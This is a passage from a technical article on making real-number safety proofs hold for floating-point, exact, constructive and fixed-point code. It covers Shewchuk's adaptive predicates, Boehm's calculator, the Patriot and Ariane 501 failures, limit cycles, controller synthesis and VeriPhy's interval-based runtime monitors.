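With c at (0, 1000), the computed difference is slightly wrong, but it exceeds the error bound by so much that c must be on the left. With c at (0, 0), c is actually about 0.7 of a unit to the left of the line, but floating point puts it exactly on the line. The computed difference of 0 is within the error bound, so the filter passes the case to a more precise calculation.

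Ozaki, Ogita and colleagues point out that running every test in a longer format is much slower and still doesn't guarantee the right result, because some inputs are too nearly collinear for that format as well.

A single wrong sign can make a geometric program fail. In *Lecture Notes on Geometric Robustness*, Shewchuk (2013) describes how his own program for Delaunay triangulation produced a nonsensical result because one circle test contradicted earlier line tests. A Delaunay triangulation joins points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. A program can survive wrong test results if some slightly different input would have made them all correct, but no input could have produced this combination. Shewchuk adds that treating nearly collinear points as collinear doesn't generally help, since the results can still contradict one another. A program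 may therefore need exact tests even when its input is imprecise.

### Recovering the lost digits

When the filter fails, Shewchuk's method recovers the digits that rounding removed instead of starting again. To add a and b, where a is at least as large in magnitude as b, the program computes the rounded sum x and then y = b − (x − a). Both subtractions are exact, so x + y equals a + b. For 10¹⁶ + 1, x is 10¹⁶ and y is 1, so the pair represents a sum that doesn't fit in a single floating-point number. A longer sequence of operations recovers the rounding error in a product by splitting each factor into two halves. In the second example above, it represents the second product as 10¹⁶ and −1, which gives the true difference of 1.

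The orientation test has four stages:

- Stage A is the ordinary floating-point calculation with its error bound.
- Stage B recovers the rounding errors of the two products, and its result is exact if the four subtractions at the start were exact. They often are, because nearby points tend to have coordinates within a factor of two of each other, as Sterbenz's theorem requires.
- Stage C adds an approximate correction for any rounding in those subtractions.
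- Stage D computes the full exact result, which takes at most sixteen floating-point numbers.

Shewchuk timed the test on a 225 MHz processor and counted how often each stage gave the final result in a triangulation of a million points on a tilted grid. Such grids contain many nearly collinear points.

| Final stage | Time per test | Number of tests on the tilted grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 to 0.28 µs | 9,318,610 |
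| B | 1.89 µs | 121,081 |
| C | 2.14 µs | 118 |
| D | 8.35 µs | 3 |

Ordinary floating point without an error bound took about 0.15 µs. The adaptive tests added about 8% to the running time of the whole program for random points and 29% for the tilted grid. In three dimensions they added 35% for random points, but points near the surface of a sphere made the program eleven times slower. On a tilted three-dimensional grid, the floating-point program went into an infinite loop, so the overhead could not be measured, while the adaptive version finished in 108.5 seconds.

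A program can also use an error bound that its developers calculated in advance from the largest permitted inputs. This saves time in each test and makes the proof simpler, but the bound has to be larger. For a million points near a circle, Shewchuk's filter settled all 6.3 million orientation tests at stage A. A competing tool with bounds fixed in advance sent about two thirds of the same tests to exact arithmetic.

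A correctness proof for such code must show that no number overflows or underflows on the inputs in question, because Shewchuk's theorems assume this. The compiler must also leave the operations as written, since simplifying b − ((a + b) − a) to 0 would delete the correction. Melquiond and Pion (2007), in *Formally certified floating-point filters for homogeneous geometric predicates*, verified a filter for the same orientation test with partly automated proofs.

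The geometry library CGAL also relies on exact tests. Held and Mann (2011) explain that if every test has the right sign, the combinatorial part of the result, such as which points form a triangle, is exact. Devillers (2012) ran triangulation benchmarks with the CGAL configuration "Exact predicates inexact constructions kernel", which keeps the tests exact but rounds the coordinates of any new point the program creates, such as the intersection of two lines. A proof about real numbers therefore still applies to decisions about the original points, but not automatically to decisions about the new ones. Computing intersections exactly requires fractions, which get longer if the program uses the intersections to draw further lines.

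### Numbers as procedures

Filters with an exact last stage work for expressions that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Constructive real arithmetic also covers roots, sines and exponentials. It represents a number as a procedure that takes an error tolerance and returns a fraction within that tolerance of the number. *Towards an API for the Real Numbers* (Boehm, 2020) describes an implementation in which the tolerance is a power of two, 2ⁿ, and the procedure returns a whole number of units of that size.

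To add two numbers, the program approximates each to within a quarter of the tolerance, adds the results and rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of the tolerance. Each approximation contributes an error of less than a quarter of the tolerance and the rounding adds at most half, so the total error stays below the tolerance. For √2 + 1/3 with a tolerance of 1/16, the program could use the approximations 91/64 and 21/64. Their sum is 112/64 = 28/16 = 1.75, and the true sum is about 1.7475.

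With constructive arithmetic, the programmer chooses only the final tolerance, and the library calculates the precision each intermediate step needs. In 64-bit floating point, π/2 − arctan(10²⁰) evaluates to 0. The true value is about 10⁻²⁰, and constructive arithmetic can compute it to as many correct digits as the user wants. The laws of real algebra hold, so the parts of a proof that concern arithmetic transfer directly to the program.

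Comparing constructive reals may never finish. To find the sign of a constructive real x, a program can request x to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and stop when the approximation is further from 0 than the tolerance. If x is not 0, the program eventually finds the sign. If x is 0, every approximation is compatible with a small positive value, a small negative value and 0, so the program never stops. In the braking example with ticks of 0.1 s, t − 1 is exactly 0 on the tenth tick. A controller that stored t as a constructive real and used this method to test t ≥ 1 would get no result on that tick.

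No method can fix this for all constructive reals. Boehm gives a short proof. Take any program P and define a number x between 0 and 1 by its binary digits, where the nth digit is 0 if P has stopped after at most n steps and 1 if it has not. We can compute the nth digit by running P for n steps, so x is a constructive real. If P stops at step 5, for example, x is 0.1111 in binary, or 15/16. If P never stops, all the digits are 1 and x equals 1. A method that could always decide whether x = 1 would therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

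Boehm adds that floating point has no real advantage here, because it compares only rounded numbers. He also notes that only continuous functions of constructive reals are computable. A controller that brakes at full force for x ≤ 0 and not at all for x > 0 is discontinuous at 0, so no program can implement it exactly for every constructive real.

### Overlapping tests and separation bounds

A programmer can avoid the problem by replacing "is x positive?" with a test whose two results overlap. For a small δ, the program returns either "x is greater than 0" or "x is less than δ". If x is between 0 and δ, both are true. The program always needs only one approximation of x, to within δ/2. If the approximation is at least δ/2, x must be greater than 0, and otherwise x must be less than δ.

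For braking, x is 2bd − v², and the controller continues only if the result is "greater than 0"; otherwise it brakes. So it never continues when it is too late to stop, although it may brake slightly early. With a deceleration b of 5 m/s² and δ = 0.01 m²/s², the test triggers braking at most 1 mm before the last safe point. VeriPhy's monitors use a third truth value for doubtful comparisons.

The program may give different results for the same number in the overlap, depending on how it calculated it, so the safety proof has to cover both results. This is easy if braking early is harmless. But overlapping tests cannot establish equality, so they are unsuitable for checking whether a vote has reached exactly two thirds.

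Separation bounds keep the original test but apply to fewer numbers. A separation bound for an expression, such as a formula with square roots, is a positive number s calculated from that expression. The expression's value is either exactly 0 or at least s in size. Take 577 − √m, where m is a whole number. Multiplying it by 577 + √m gives 577² − m, a whole number. If 577 − √m is not 0, that product is at least 1 in size, so 577 − √m is at least 1/(577 + √m) in size. For m near 333,000, this bound is about 0.00087, so a program can determine the sign by computing 577 − √m to within 0.0004. If the result is at most 0.0004 in size, the true value is exactly 0, as for m = 332,929. If the result is larger, its sign is correct, as for m = 332,928.

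This comparison would be easier to make by squaring, but similar reasoning works for expressions with several roots. With k different square roots, the argument may require multiplying together 2ᵏ versions of the expression with different signs, and each additional root can double the number of digits needed. Shewchuk reports that the geometry library LEDA combines separation bounds with floating-point filters and symbolic square roots, which sometimes takes a great deal of computation.

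Exponentials and trigonometric functions are harder still. Boehm cites a procedure for deciding equality that finishes unless it encounters a counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. Even so, deciding equality can take impractically long. The number 1 − e^(−e¹⁰⁰⁰) differs from 1, but showing this by computing digits would require more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

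### A calculator and a robot

Boehm used constructive reals in Google's Android calculator, which had passed 500 million installations by 2020. Users of an earlier version complained that whole-number results appeared with endless zeros, because the calculator couldn't confirm that the remaining digits were all 0. He changed it to store each number as a fraction times a constructive real and, where possible, to attach a label such as "1", "π" or "the square root of 2" to the real. Many comparisons then need only the labels. Two fractions can be compared directly, and a fraction can never equal a nonzero fraction times √2, so computing more digits will eventually show which is larger. A function named isComparable checks in advance whether a comparison is certain to finish.

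The labels cover sin 65° − sin 115°, which the calculator displays as 0, but not π² − π². The library also keeps exact fractions from growing uncontrollably by switching to constructive reals when a fraction exceeds 10,000 bits.

Boehm considers the library unsuitable for most programs that perform billions of floating-point operations. When he used it on a server processor to check the accuracy of Java's mathematical functions, each check took from 3 microseconds for a division to 926 microseconds for a tangent. Long chains of operations caused more trouble. Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... one term at a time and printing 1,000 digits took 3 milliseconds for 1,000 terms and 123 milliseconds for 5,000. With 10,000 terms, the program ran out of stack memory and failed. Splitting the sum into halves let it handle 10,000 terms in 28 milliseconds. A developer of safety-critical code would have to prove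 that no sequence of inputs could create such a long chain.

Anand and Knepper (2015) used constructive reals to control a robot. Their framework, *ROSCoq*, is for writing robot programs and proving properties of them in Coq, the theorem prover now called Rocq. They stated the laws of motion and the behaviour of the robot's devices as axioms, with allowance for imperfect hardware. They then wrote a program that computes the commands for reaching a target position, proved properties of the program and the robot together, and ran the program on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot. The proof and the running program use the same constructive reals, so no separate step is needed to transfer the proof to the program's arithmetic. But the axioms may not describe the actual robot accurately, and the proof does not cover the software layer that connects the program to the robot. The program also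 computes commands only once per request, which is much less demanding than running a control loop a hundred times a second.

Constructive proofs require extra work too, because they cannot assume that every real number is either positive or not. Many ordinary proofs begin by dividing into those two cases. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, instead formalises the standard continuous-time mathematics that roboticists know. It contrasts this with most related work in Rocq, which has constructive or computational aims. Such a proof is more familiar to engineers, but it provides no arithmetic for the program to run, so it must still be transferred to the arithmetic the program uses.

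### Deadlines and deliberately slow inputs

A program that is exact only when a decision is close takes longest over close decisions. In a vehicle, those may be the decisions it has to make fastest. Shewchuk's orientation test was at least thirty times slower when it reached the last stage than when the filter succeeded. His test of whether a point lies inside a sphere took 2.1 microseconds at best and 464 at worst. It averaged 96 microseconds for points near the surface of a sphere.

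The worst-case running time of these tests has a limit because the expression and the length of its inputs are fixed. If engineers reserve enough time for the exact stage in every cycle, no input can cause a missed deadline. The filter reduces the average processor time but not the time they have to reserve. Comparisons of constructive reals have no worst-case limit unless the programmer adds an overlap or a separation bound.

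If engineers reserve only the average time, an adversary can exploit the gap between average and worst-case time. Noisy sensor readings rarely line up to sixteen digits, but anyone who can supply map data or messages can choose coordinates that do. Regular structures such as grids can cause slow tests even without an adversary.

The usual way to handle a test that might never finish is to set a time limit. Boehm's calculator runs each calculation in a background thread and stops it if it takes too long. Boehm also suggests extending the library so that a calculation can return "couldn't do that" instead of running indefinitely. A controller could similarly brake unless a test returns "safe" before the deadline. The safety proof would then have to show that every "safe" result is correct and that the timer works, but not that the test always finishes.

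Using a default action when the time limit expires works only if that action is safe in every state where the limit could expire. Stopping may be safe on an empty road but not on a railway crossing. An adversary who can trigger the default at will can also keep a vehicle from moving, even without causing a collision.

If braking is an acceptable default, the exact stage may be unnecessary. The controller can run the filter and brake whenever the result is within the error bound. In the orientation example, with coordinates around 100 million, this would affect only positions within about five units of the line. If a unit is a micrometre, the vehicle loses almost nothing. An exact second stage is more useful where neither result is a safe default, as in a vote count, or where many results must be consistent with each other, as in a triangulated map.

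## What can be proved of fixed-point code, and where does it go wrong?

Fixed-point numbers always take up the same number of bits, so fixed-point code avoids the unpredictable running times of exact arithmetic. It also runs on processors that have no floating-point hardware. But the programmer has to decide in advance how large each number may become and how finely to represent it. A wrong decision can make the code violate a property that was proved for real numbers.

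### Scaling and multiplication

A fixed-point format specifies a word length, which is the total number of bits, and the position of the binary point, which separates the whole part from the fraction. That position is recorded only in the program's types or the programmer's notes, so the hardware cannot detect when a program adds a number with 15 fractional bits to one with 8.

*Issues with rounding in the GCC implementation of the ISO 18037:2008 standard* (Mikaitis, 2020) uses a 32-bit format with a sign bit, 16 integer bits and 15 fractional bits. Each number is stored as an integer multiple of 2⁻¹⁵, so the integer 49152 represents 1.5, and the largest number is just under 65536.

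Addition is exact unless it overflows. Multiplying two stored integers gives a product in units of 2⁻³⁰, which the program has to shift right by 15 places to get back to units of 2⁻¹⁵. For 1.5 × 1.5, the product is 2,415,919,104 and the shift gives 73,728, which represents 2.25. Although 2.25 is small, the product before the shift is larger than any signed 32-bit integer, so the program needs 64 bits to hold it.

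The shift discards 15 bits (truncation), which causes an error of less than one unit. If the program first adds half a unit, it rounds to the nearest unit and the error is at most half a unit. For example, three units times 1/4 is 0.75 units, which becomes 0 with truncation and 1 with rounding. For negative numbers, replacing the shift with a division by 2¹⁵ can change the result, because a shift rounds −0.75 down to −1 while integer division in C rounds it to 0.

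### Exact integers, inexact fractions

Fixed-point arithmetic is exact in the sense that each operation returns a definite integer, so a theorem about those integers holds for the running program without any error analysis. But the integer often differs from the result in real arithmetic, so a theorem about real numbers still needs an argument about rounding error.

A correct proof of what fixed-point code computes does not show that the result equals the value in real arithmetic. *GNATprove Tips and Tricks* (2015) gives an example using GNATprove, AdaCore's prover for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The program approximates π as 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … − 1/19), using ten fractions in units of 2⁻²⁰. GNATprove automatically proved that the program's exact result is 3189596 units, or about 3.0418358. In real arithmetic the sum is about 3.0418396, four units more,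 because the program truncates each fraction before adding it.

GNATprove could prove this because automatic provers handle integer addition well. A 32-bit floating-point version of the program was harder, and the prover could only show that its result lay between 3.0418 and 3.0419. Multiplication and division were difficult for the provers in both formats. For a refined approximation that uses them, AdaCore could prove only that the fixed-point result lay between 0 and 100. In the floating-point version, the prover could not even show that one intermediate value, actually about −0.35, lay between −10,000 and 10,000.

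A year later the advantage had partly reversed. GNATprove had begun to use Z3, a solver that reasons directly about floating-point operations. According to AdaCore's *GNATprove Tips and Tricks* (2016), it now proved three of the four results exactly, and the exception was the fixed-point program with division. Fixed-point code is easy to reason about only if the rounding rule is specified, and Ada lets a compiler round a fixed-point quotient either up or down, so the source code alone does not determine the result. For floating point, AdaCore's *Semantics of Floating Point Operations* specifies rounding to nearest with ties to even, which allows only one result. A separate analyser proved the fourth result by assuming the GNAT compiler's choices.

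### What programming languages promise

Ada has had fixed-point types for decades. The programmer gives a maximum step size, called the delta. The Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *Fixed Point Types* defines the type's values as whole multiples of a unit called the small, which by default is a power of two no larger than the delta. GNAT uses the largest such power, according to GNU's *implementation defined characteristics*.

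This default can surprise a programmer who declares a type with a delta of 0.1 for the braking clock in the first section. The unit is then 1/16 s, so the tick of 0.1 s must be rounded to either 1/16 or 2/16. The controller brakes on the sixteenth tick with 1/16 and on the eighth with 2/16, instead of on the tenth. The programmer can avoid this by setting the small to 0.1, or by declaring a decimal type, whose small always equals its delta.

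The Ada Reference Manual's *Model of Fixed Point Arithmetic* requires exact results from addition, subtraction and comparison unless they overflow. For multiplication and division, it usually allows the multiple of the result type's unit just below or just above the true result. If the units are incompatible, as when a program multiplies two numbers in tenths to get a product in units of 2⁻¹⁵, the compiler may define a wider set of allowed results. The Annotated Ada Reference Manual is stricter about decimal types, whose products and quotients must be truncated toward zero unless the programmer asks for rounding.

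A proof about source code also relies on the library routines that carry out fixed-point multiplication, division and conversion. de Rodat (2021), in *[Ada] Prove double precision integer arithmetic unit*, announced a GNATprove proof of these routines for GNAT.

C's fixed-point extension, ISO 18037, is looser. It permits an error of almost two units in a multiplication or division, unless the programmer requests full precision with an instruction to the compiler. Mikaitis found that this instruction had no effect in version 9.2.1 of the GCC compiler. GCC also truncated constants. In units of 2⁻¹⁵, 0.04 is 1310.72, and GCC stored 1310 instead of the closer 1311, even though rounding a constant during compilation would not slow the program down.

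Mikaitis also found that mixing formats could break the rule that ab > a when a > 0 and b > 1. When he multiplied a = 2⁻³² by b = 65535, GCC returned 0 because it first converted both numbers to a common format with only 31 fractional bits, which reduced a to 0. A program could check that a > 0 and b > 1 just before multiplying and still get 0. Using ordinary integers and writing out every shift avoids these uncertainties, but the programmer then has to keep track of the binary point.

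### The Patriot clock

A truncated constant contributed to the best-known failure of fixed-point arithmetic. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report on the incident, attributed the failure to a time calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran.

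The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as an integer, so the count was exact. The error arose when the software converted the count to seconds. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the software multiplied the count by 0.1 truncated to 23 binary digits after the point. In units of 2⁻²³, 0.1 is 838,860.8, and dropping the 0.8 makes the constant too small by one part in 2²⁰. After the battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.3433 s, the figure in the official report.

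GAO puts the resulting shift in the radar's search area at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. But the same report gives the Scud's speed as Mach 5, or 3,750 mph, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Either shift would put the missile far outside the area being searched.

The truncated constant does not explain the miss on its own. To predict where a missile will be, the software needs the time between two radar pulses. If it converts both times with the same constant, almost all the error cancels, and the interval is wrong by only 0.0001%. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine for fast missiles but had not called it everywhere it was needed. The software could therefore subtract a time converted with the old constant c from one converted with a better constant c′:

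T₂c′ − T₁c = (T₂ − T₁)c′ + T₁(c′ − c)

The last term grows with the clock reading T₁ and reaches 0.3433 s after 100 hours, so a partial improvement in accuracy did more damage than the original error. Subtracting the integer counts first and converting the difference once would have eliminated the accumulated error, even with the poor constant. Rounding the constant to the nearest unit would only have reduced the error to a quarter of its size.

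Israeli data had shown a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours of running, which implied that tracking would fail after about 20 hours. The Army told users only that "very long" run times could cause problems, without saying how long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Skeel adds that people seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so correct arithmetic might not have saved the barracks.

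### When a number doesn't fit

Every fixed-point format has a largest number, and a program needs a rule for results beyond it. An 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127, so 100 + 100 does not fit. With wraparound, the machine keeps only the last eight bits, which is the same as adding or subtracting 256 until the result is in range. With saturation, it returns the nearest limit. It can also raise an exception, which interrupts the calculation.

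| Policy | 100 + 100 | (100 + 100) − 100 | 100 + (100 − 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wraparound | −56 | 100 | 100 |
| Saturation | 127 | 27 | 100 |
| Exception | interrupted | interrupted | 100 |

Wraparound addition is associative, and a long sum comes out right if its true total is in range, even if partial sums overflow. But it does not preserve order, so adding a positive number can turn a large positive steering command into a large negative one. Saturating addition preserves order, since a ≤ b still implies a + c ≤ b + c, but it is not associative, so a proof that regroups a sum no longer applies.

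Some languages do not fully define what happens on overflow. In C, overflow of an ordinary signed integer has no defined result, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete a test such as "if a + 1 < a" that a programmer wrote to detect it. In Ada, overflow may raise an exception or give a result that the compiler's makers choose, depending on the machine and type.

It is usually safest to prove, by range analysis, that no overflow can occur. Range analysis starts with bounds on the inputs and works out bounds on every later value, including intermediate ones. In the smoothing loop that replaces y with (9y + s)/10, the sensor reading s stays between −100 and 100. If y starts in the same range, it stays there, because (9 × 100 + 100)/10 is 100. Seven integer bits and a sign are enough for y. But before the division, 9y + s can reach 1000, which needs ten integer bits. A word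 of fixed length then has three fewer bits for the fraction, unless the program uses a longer word for that value. Tools can choose such word lengths automatically.

A clock's value has no fixed range because it keeps growing. A signed 32-bit counter that ticks every 1/65536 of a second overflows after about nine hours, while one that ticks every tenth of a second lasts almost seven years. The range proof for a clock has to include a limit on running time or a safe way to reset the clock.

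### Ariane 501

A range proof holds only if its assumptions about the inputs are true. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to a conversion from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value being converted, which was related to horizontal velocity, was too large for the integer, so the conversion raised an exception.

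The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow during conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within a target of 80%, reasoning that those variables were physically limited or had a large margin. The software came from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

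This error led to the loss of the rocket because of the overflow policy. Any exception shut down the processor, because the designers assumed the cause would be a random hardware fault and an identical backup could take over. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason, at most 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

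The calculation that overflowed had no purpose after lift-off, so a saturated value would probably have done no harm. Saturation is not always the right choice, however, since a saturated speed could make a controller underestimate its stopping distance. The proof has to cover what the program does after an overflow as well as the arithmetic before it. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrections for both: switching off the unneeded function after lift-off, no longer shutting down the processor on a fault, and testing the unit with simulated real trajectories.

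The Patriot and Ariane errors both occurred during conversion between number formats, so neither accident shows that floating point would have been safer. The Patriot software lost accuracy when converting an exact integer to floating point, and the Ariane software failed when converting a valid floating-point number that was too large for the integer format. A proof about either format alone would have missed these errors.

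### Values that never reach zero

Even without overflow, rounding can break a proof that a system settles to 0. In real arithmetic, repeatedly replacing y with 0.9y brings y arbitrarily close to 0. But if y is a whole number of units and the program rounds each result to the nearest unit, y can get stuck. When y is 4, 0.9y is 3.6, which rounds back to 4, so y stays at 4 forever.

If the loop multiplies by −0.9, y alternates between 4 and −4, which engineers call a limit cycle. For a factor a between 0 and 1, rounding can hold any value below 0.5/(1 − a) units in place. This bound is 5 units for a = 0.9 but 500 for a = 0.999, so a slow filter with 8 fractional bits could stay at almost 2 instead of decaying to 0.

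Rounding toward zero fixes the loop with factor 0.9, which then runs through 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Rounding down with a shift fixes it only for positive numbers, because any negative value from −1 to −9 stays where it is.

Overflow can cause much larger cycles. Consider a filter in which each new value is −1.5 times the previous one minus 0.8 times the one before that. In real arithmetic, its values decay to zero. In 8-bit integers with wraparound and rounding to nearest, starting from 78 and 78, the next value rounds to −179, which wraps to 77. The one after that rounds to −178, which wraps to 78, and the filter then alternates between 77 and 78 forever. Saturation breaks associativity but behaves much better here, since the filter's values shrink until they repeat 0, 1, −2, 2, −1.

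A proof that y eventually reaches 0 therefore does not transfer to the rounded program, but a proof that y ends up within a few units of 0 may still transfer. Safety proofs often need only this weaker result. For example, a vehicle can stay within its lane without converging to the lane's exact centre.

### Checking every bit

Bit-precise model checking works on the program's actual integers, so it needs no separate error analysis. The checker translates each operation, including any truncation and overflow, into a logical formula about individual bits. A solver then searches for inputs that violate the property. Any input it finds gives the developer a concrete failing case. If it finds none, the property holds for every input over the number of steps the formula covers.

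Abate, Bessa and colleagues, in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, used this method to design controllers as well as check them. They considered physical systems with linear equations of motion, such as a cruise control, a helicopter and an inverted pendulum. The state x (for example, a position and a speed) changes at each time step according to x ← Ax + Bu, where u = −Kx is the controller's command. The task is to find numbers for K that keep every state variable between −1.5 and 1.5 for ever, provided each starts between −0.5 and 0.5.

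The design tool alternates between guessing and checking:

- The solver looks for a K that makes the system stable in real arithmetic and keeps it safe for k steps from one starting state, with the controller's rounding included.
- The bit-precise checker tests that K for k steps from every corner of the range of starting states. With three state variables there are eight corners.
- Because the checker also represents the physical system with limited precision, a further check uses interval arithmetic to bound that error.
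- The last check asks whether k steps are enough to cover all later times. An oscillating system should have gone through a full turn and come closer to zero.

If a check fails, the tool tries another K, represents the physical system more precisely, or examines more steps. If no K works, it shortens the time step, which starts at 1 s and can go as low as 0.0001 s.

Abate and colleagues report on 19 systems with up to five state variables. The controllers used either 16-bit fixed point, with 8 integer and 8 fractional bits, or 16-bit floating point.

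| | Fixed point | Floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within five hours | 17 | 19 |
| Median time when solved | about 15 s | about 19 s |
| Helicopter | 1,116 s | 168 s |
| Magnetic pointer | 1,071 s | 208 s |
| Magnetic suspension | 57 s | 998 s |
| Steam drum | not solved | 21 s |

The list includes only systems that the tool could solve in at least one format, so these figures are not success rates. For a given time step, the fixed-point controllers were generally quicker to design. But they often lacked the precision to control the system at long time steps, so the tool had to try shorter ones.

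The checks follow the rounded arithmetic exactly for k steps from each corner, but extending their result to every starting state and all later times is less well justified. The argument that corners are enough assumes that the whole system is linear, so that a path starting between two corners always stays between their paths. Rounding makes the system nonlinear. For example, the system x ← 2x − u with u = 1.5x halves x at every step in real arithmetic. Suppose the controller instead reads x in steps of 0.5, truncating toward zero. From 0.5, x alternates between 0.25 and 0.5. From 0.49, the controller reads 0 and outputs u = 0, so x goes to 0.98 and then to 1.21. If the limit were 1, both corners, 0.5 and −0.5, would pass the check, but 0.49 would fail.

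The argument about later times has a similar weakness. Abate and colleagues accept that rounding prevents the system from settling exactly at zero, and estimate where it settles by assuming the same error at every step. For the loop that multiplies by −0.9, a constant error of half a unit would leave y about a quarter of a unit from zero. But rounding errors change sign with y, so y can keep alternating between 4 and −4.

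Neither problem shows that any of the 19 controllers is unsafe. Their steps of 1/256 are much finer than the 0.5 in this example, and the limit of 1.5 leaves a wide margin. A complete proof could reuse the earlier argument for the rounded loop 4x(1 − x), by showing that some safe set contains every starting state and that no single step leads out of it.

### Speed and energy

Whether fixed point saves time depends mainly on the processor. Mikaitis notes that processors for embedded systems often have to use so little power that they can't include floating-point hardware, and gives battery-powered medical devices with the integer-only ARM Cortex-M3 as an example. On such a chip, a fixed-point addition is a single instruction, while a floating-point addition needs a software routine to align the two significands, add them, normalise the sum and round it.

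On a processor with floating-point hardware, fixed-point code can be slower than floating-point code. A floating-point multiplication is one instruction, while a fixed-point one needs a long multiplication, a shift and often an addition for rounding, plus any check for overflow. Fixed point may still save memory if short words are precise enough.

On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the developer can configure, each bit of word length takes up circuitry. A developer who proves that a value needs only 11 bits can build an 11-bit adder, which is smaller than a standard one and doesn't need the shifting circuits of a floating-point adder.

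A controller's energy use depends on both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second. If coarse fixed-point numbers force the controller to run at a shorter time step, as they sometimes did for Abate and colleagues, it performs more operations every second, which can cancel part or all of the energy saved on each one.

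## How can a real-number safety proof be run on 32-bit integers?

Bit-precise checking starts from the program's integers and has difficulty covering all later times. A real-number proof already covers them, so the alternative is to start there and carry the proof over to integers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) did this for a small robot, with machine-checked proofs connecting the robot's equation of motion to its machine code. The program uses interval arithmetic on integers, and the proof transfers because the bounds contain the true values.

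### The robot and its safety proof

The robot drives in a straight line towards an obstacle at distance d. Its controller runs at least once every ε seconds and sets the speed v. If d ≥ εV, where V is the top speed, the controller may choose any speed from 0 to V. Otherwise it must stop. The controller also resets a timer t to 0 on every run. Between runs, d shrinks at the rate v and t grows to at most ε. The proof must show that d never becomes negative.

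The proof relies on the inequality d ≥ v(ε − t), which means that the robot cannot pass the obstacle before the controller runs again. At t = 0 it holds because either v = 0 or d ≥ εV ≥ εv. As the robot moves, both sides shrink at the same rate, v, so the inequality still holds. Since t never exceeds ε, the right side is never negative, so d isn't either. The next cycle starts with d ≥ 0 again, so the argument covers any number of cycles.

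The proof holds whichever permitted speed the controller chooses. It establishes a control envelope, the set of actions that are safe in each state. Engineers can therefore write the controller in any language and leave it unverified, as long as a monitor checks each choice. The controller can even be a neural network, as in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues.

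### Deriving the monitors

ModelPlex, the part of KeYmaera X that derives monitors, starts from a question about the model. Given the values before the controller ran and the values it proposes, could the model have made the same change? A running robot can't answer this directly, because the model contains a loop and a differential equation. ModelPlex replaces the question with a series of simpler ones, each at least as strict as the one before. It reduces the loop to a single pass, removes the differential equation but keeps its time limit, and works through the controller's branches until only arithmetic remains. For the robot, the result is essentially:

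(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V, or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d

The plus signs mark the proposed values. KeYmaera X proves that the model permits any proposal that satisfies this formula, so the safety proof covers every such proposal.

A second monitor, the plant monitor, tests whether the physical world behaves as the model assumes. It checks that 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺), so a robot that rolls more slowly than commanded passes. The safety proof depends only on the inequality, not on the exact path. Testing the equation d⁺ = d − vt⁺ instead would fail because no real sensor would satisfy it exactly, a problem the bouncing-ball monitor also had.

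The finished program wraps both monitors around the untrusted controller. In each cycle, it does the following:

- It asks the controller for a speed.
- It evaluates the control monitor and replaces the speed with 0 unless the result is "true".
- It sends the speed to the motors and reads the sensors again.
- It evaluates the plant monitor and, unless the result is "true", leaves the loop and reports a violation.

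If the control monitor rejects a speed, the robot stops, which the proof shows is safe. But if the plant monitor's check fails, one of the proof's assumptions may be false, and no action is provably safe. The developer can add an emergency routine, but Bohrer and colleagues don't guarantee its result.

### Bounds, infinities and a third truth value

VeriPhy represents each variable by a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit signed integers, and reserves two integers to stand for plus and minus infinity. To add two variables, the program adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds separately. It computes each sum in 64 bits, where the sum of two 32-bit numbers always fits, and stores an infinity if the result doesn't fit back into 32 bits.

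An infinity therefore means a value beyond the range of a 32-bit integer, about ±2.1 billion. This can still be enough to decide a test. Suppose a car applies the braking condition v² ≤ 2bd in millimetres and seconds, with b = 5,000 mm/s². At 30 m/s with an obstacle 300 m away, v² is 900 million and 2bd is 3 billion, which becomes infinity. The left side is still smaller, so the test returns "true". At 50 m/s with an obstacle 200 m away, v² is 2.5 billion, which becomes infinity, and 2bd is 2 billion, so the test returns "false" and the car brakes. With wraparound, v² would have become about −1.8 billion, the test would have returned "true", and the car would have kept going. If both sides overflow, either could be larger, so a sound test must return "unknown".

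A test also returns "unknown" when the bounds overlap too much. The program treats a < b as true if the upper bound of a is below the lower bound of b, and as false if the lower bound of a is at least the upper bound of b. In an example from Bohrer and colleagues' slides, π lies between 3 and 4, and e lies between 2 and 3. Then π < e is false, π < e + 3 is true, and π < e + 1 is unknown, because e + 1 also lies between 3 and 4.

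"Unknown and false" is false and "unknown or true" is true, because the unknown part cannot change the result. A proposal to stop therefore passes the control monitor even if d ≥ εV is unknown. Most other combinations with an unknown part are unknown.

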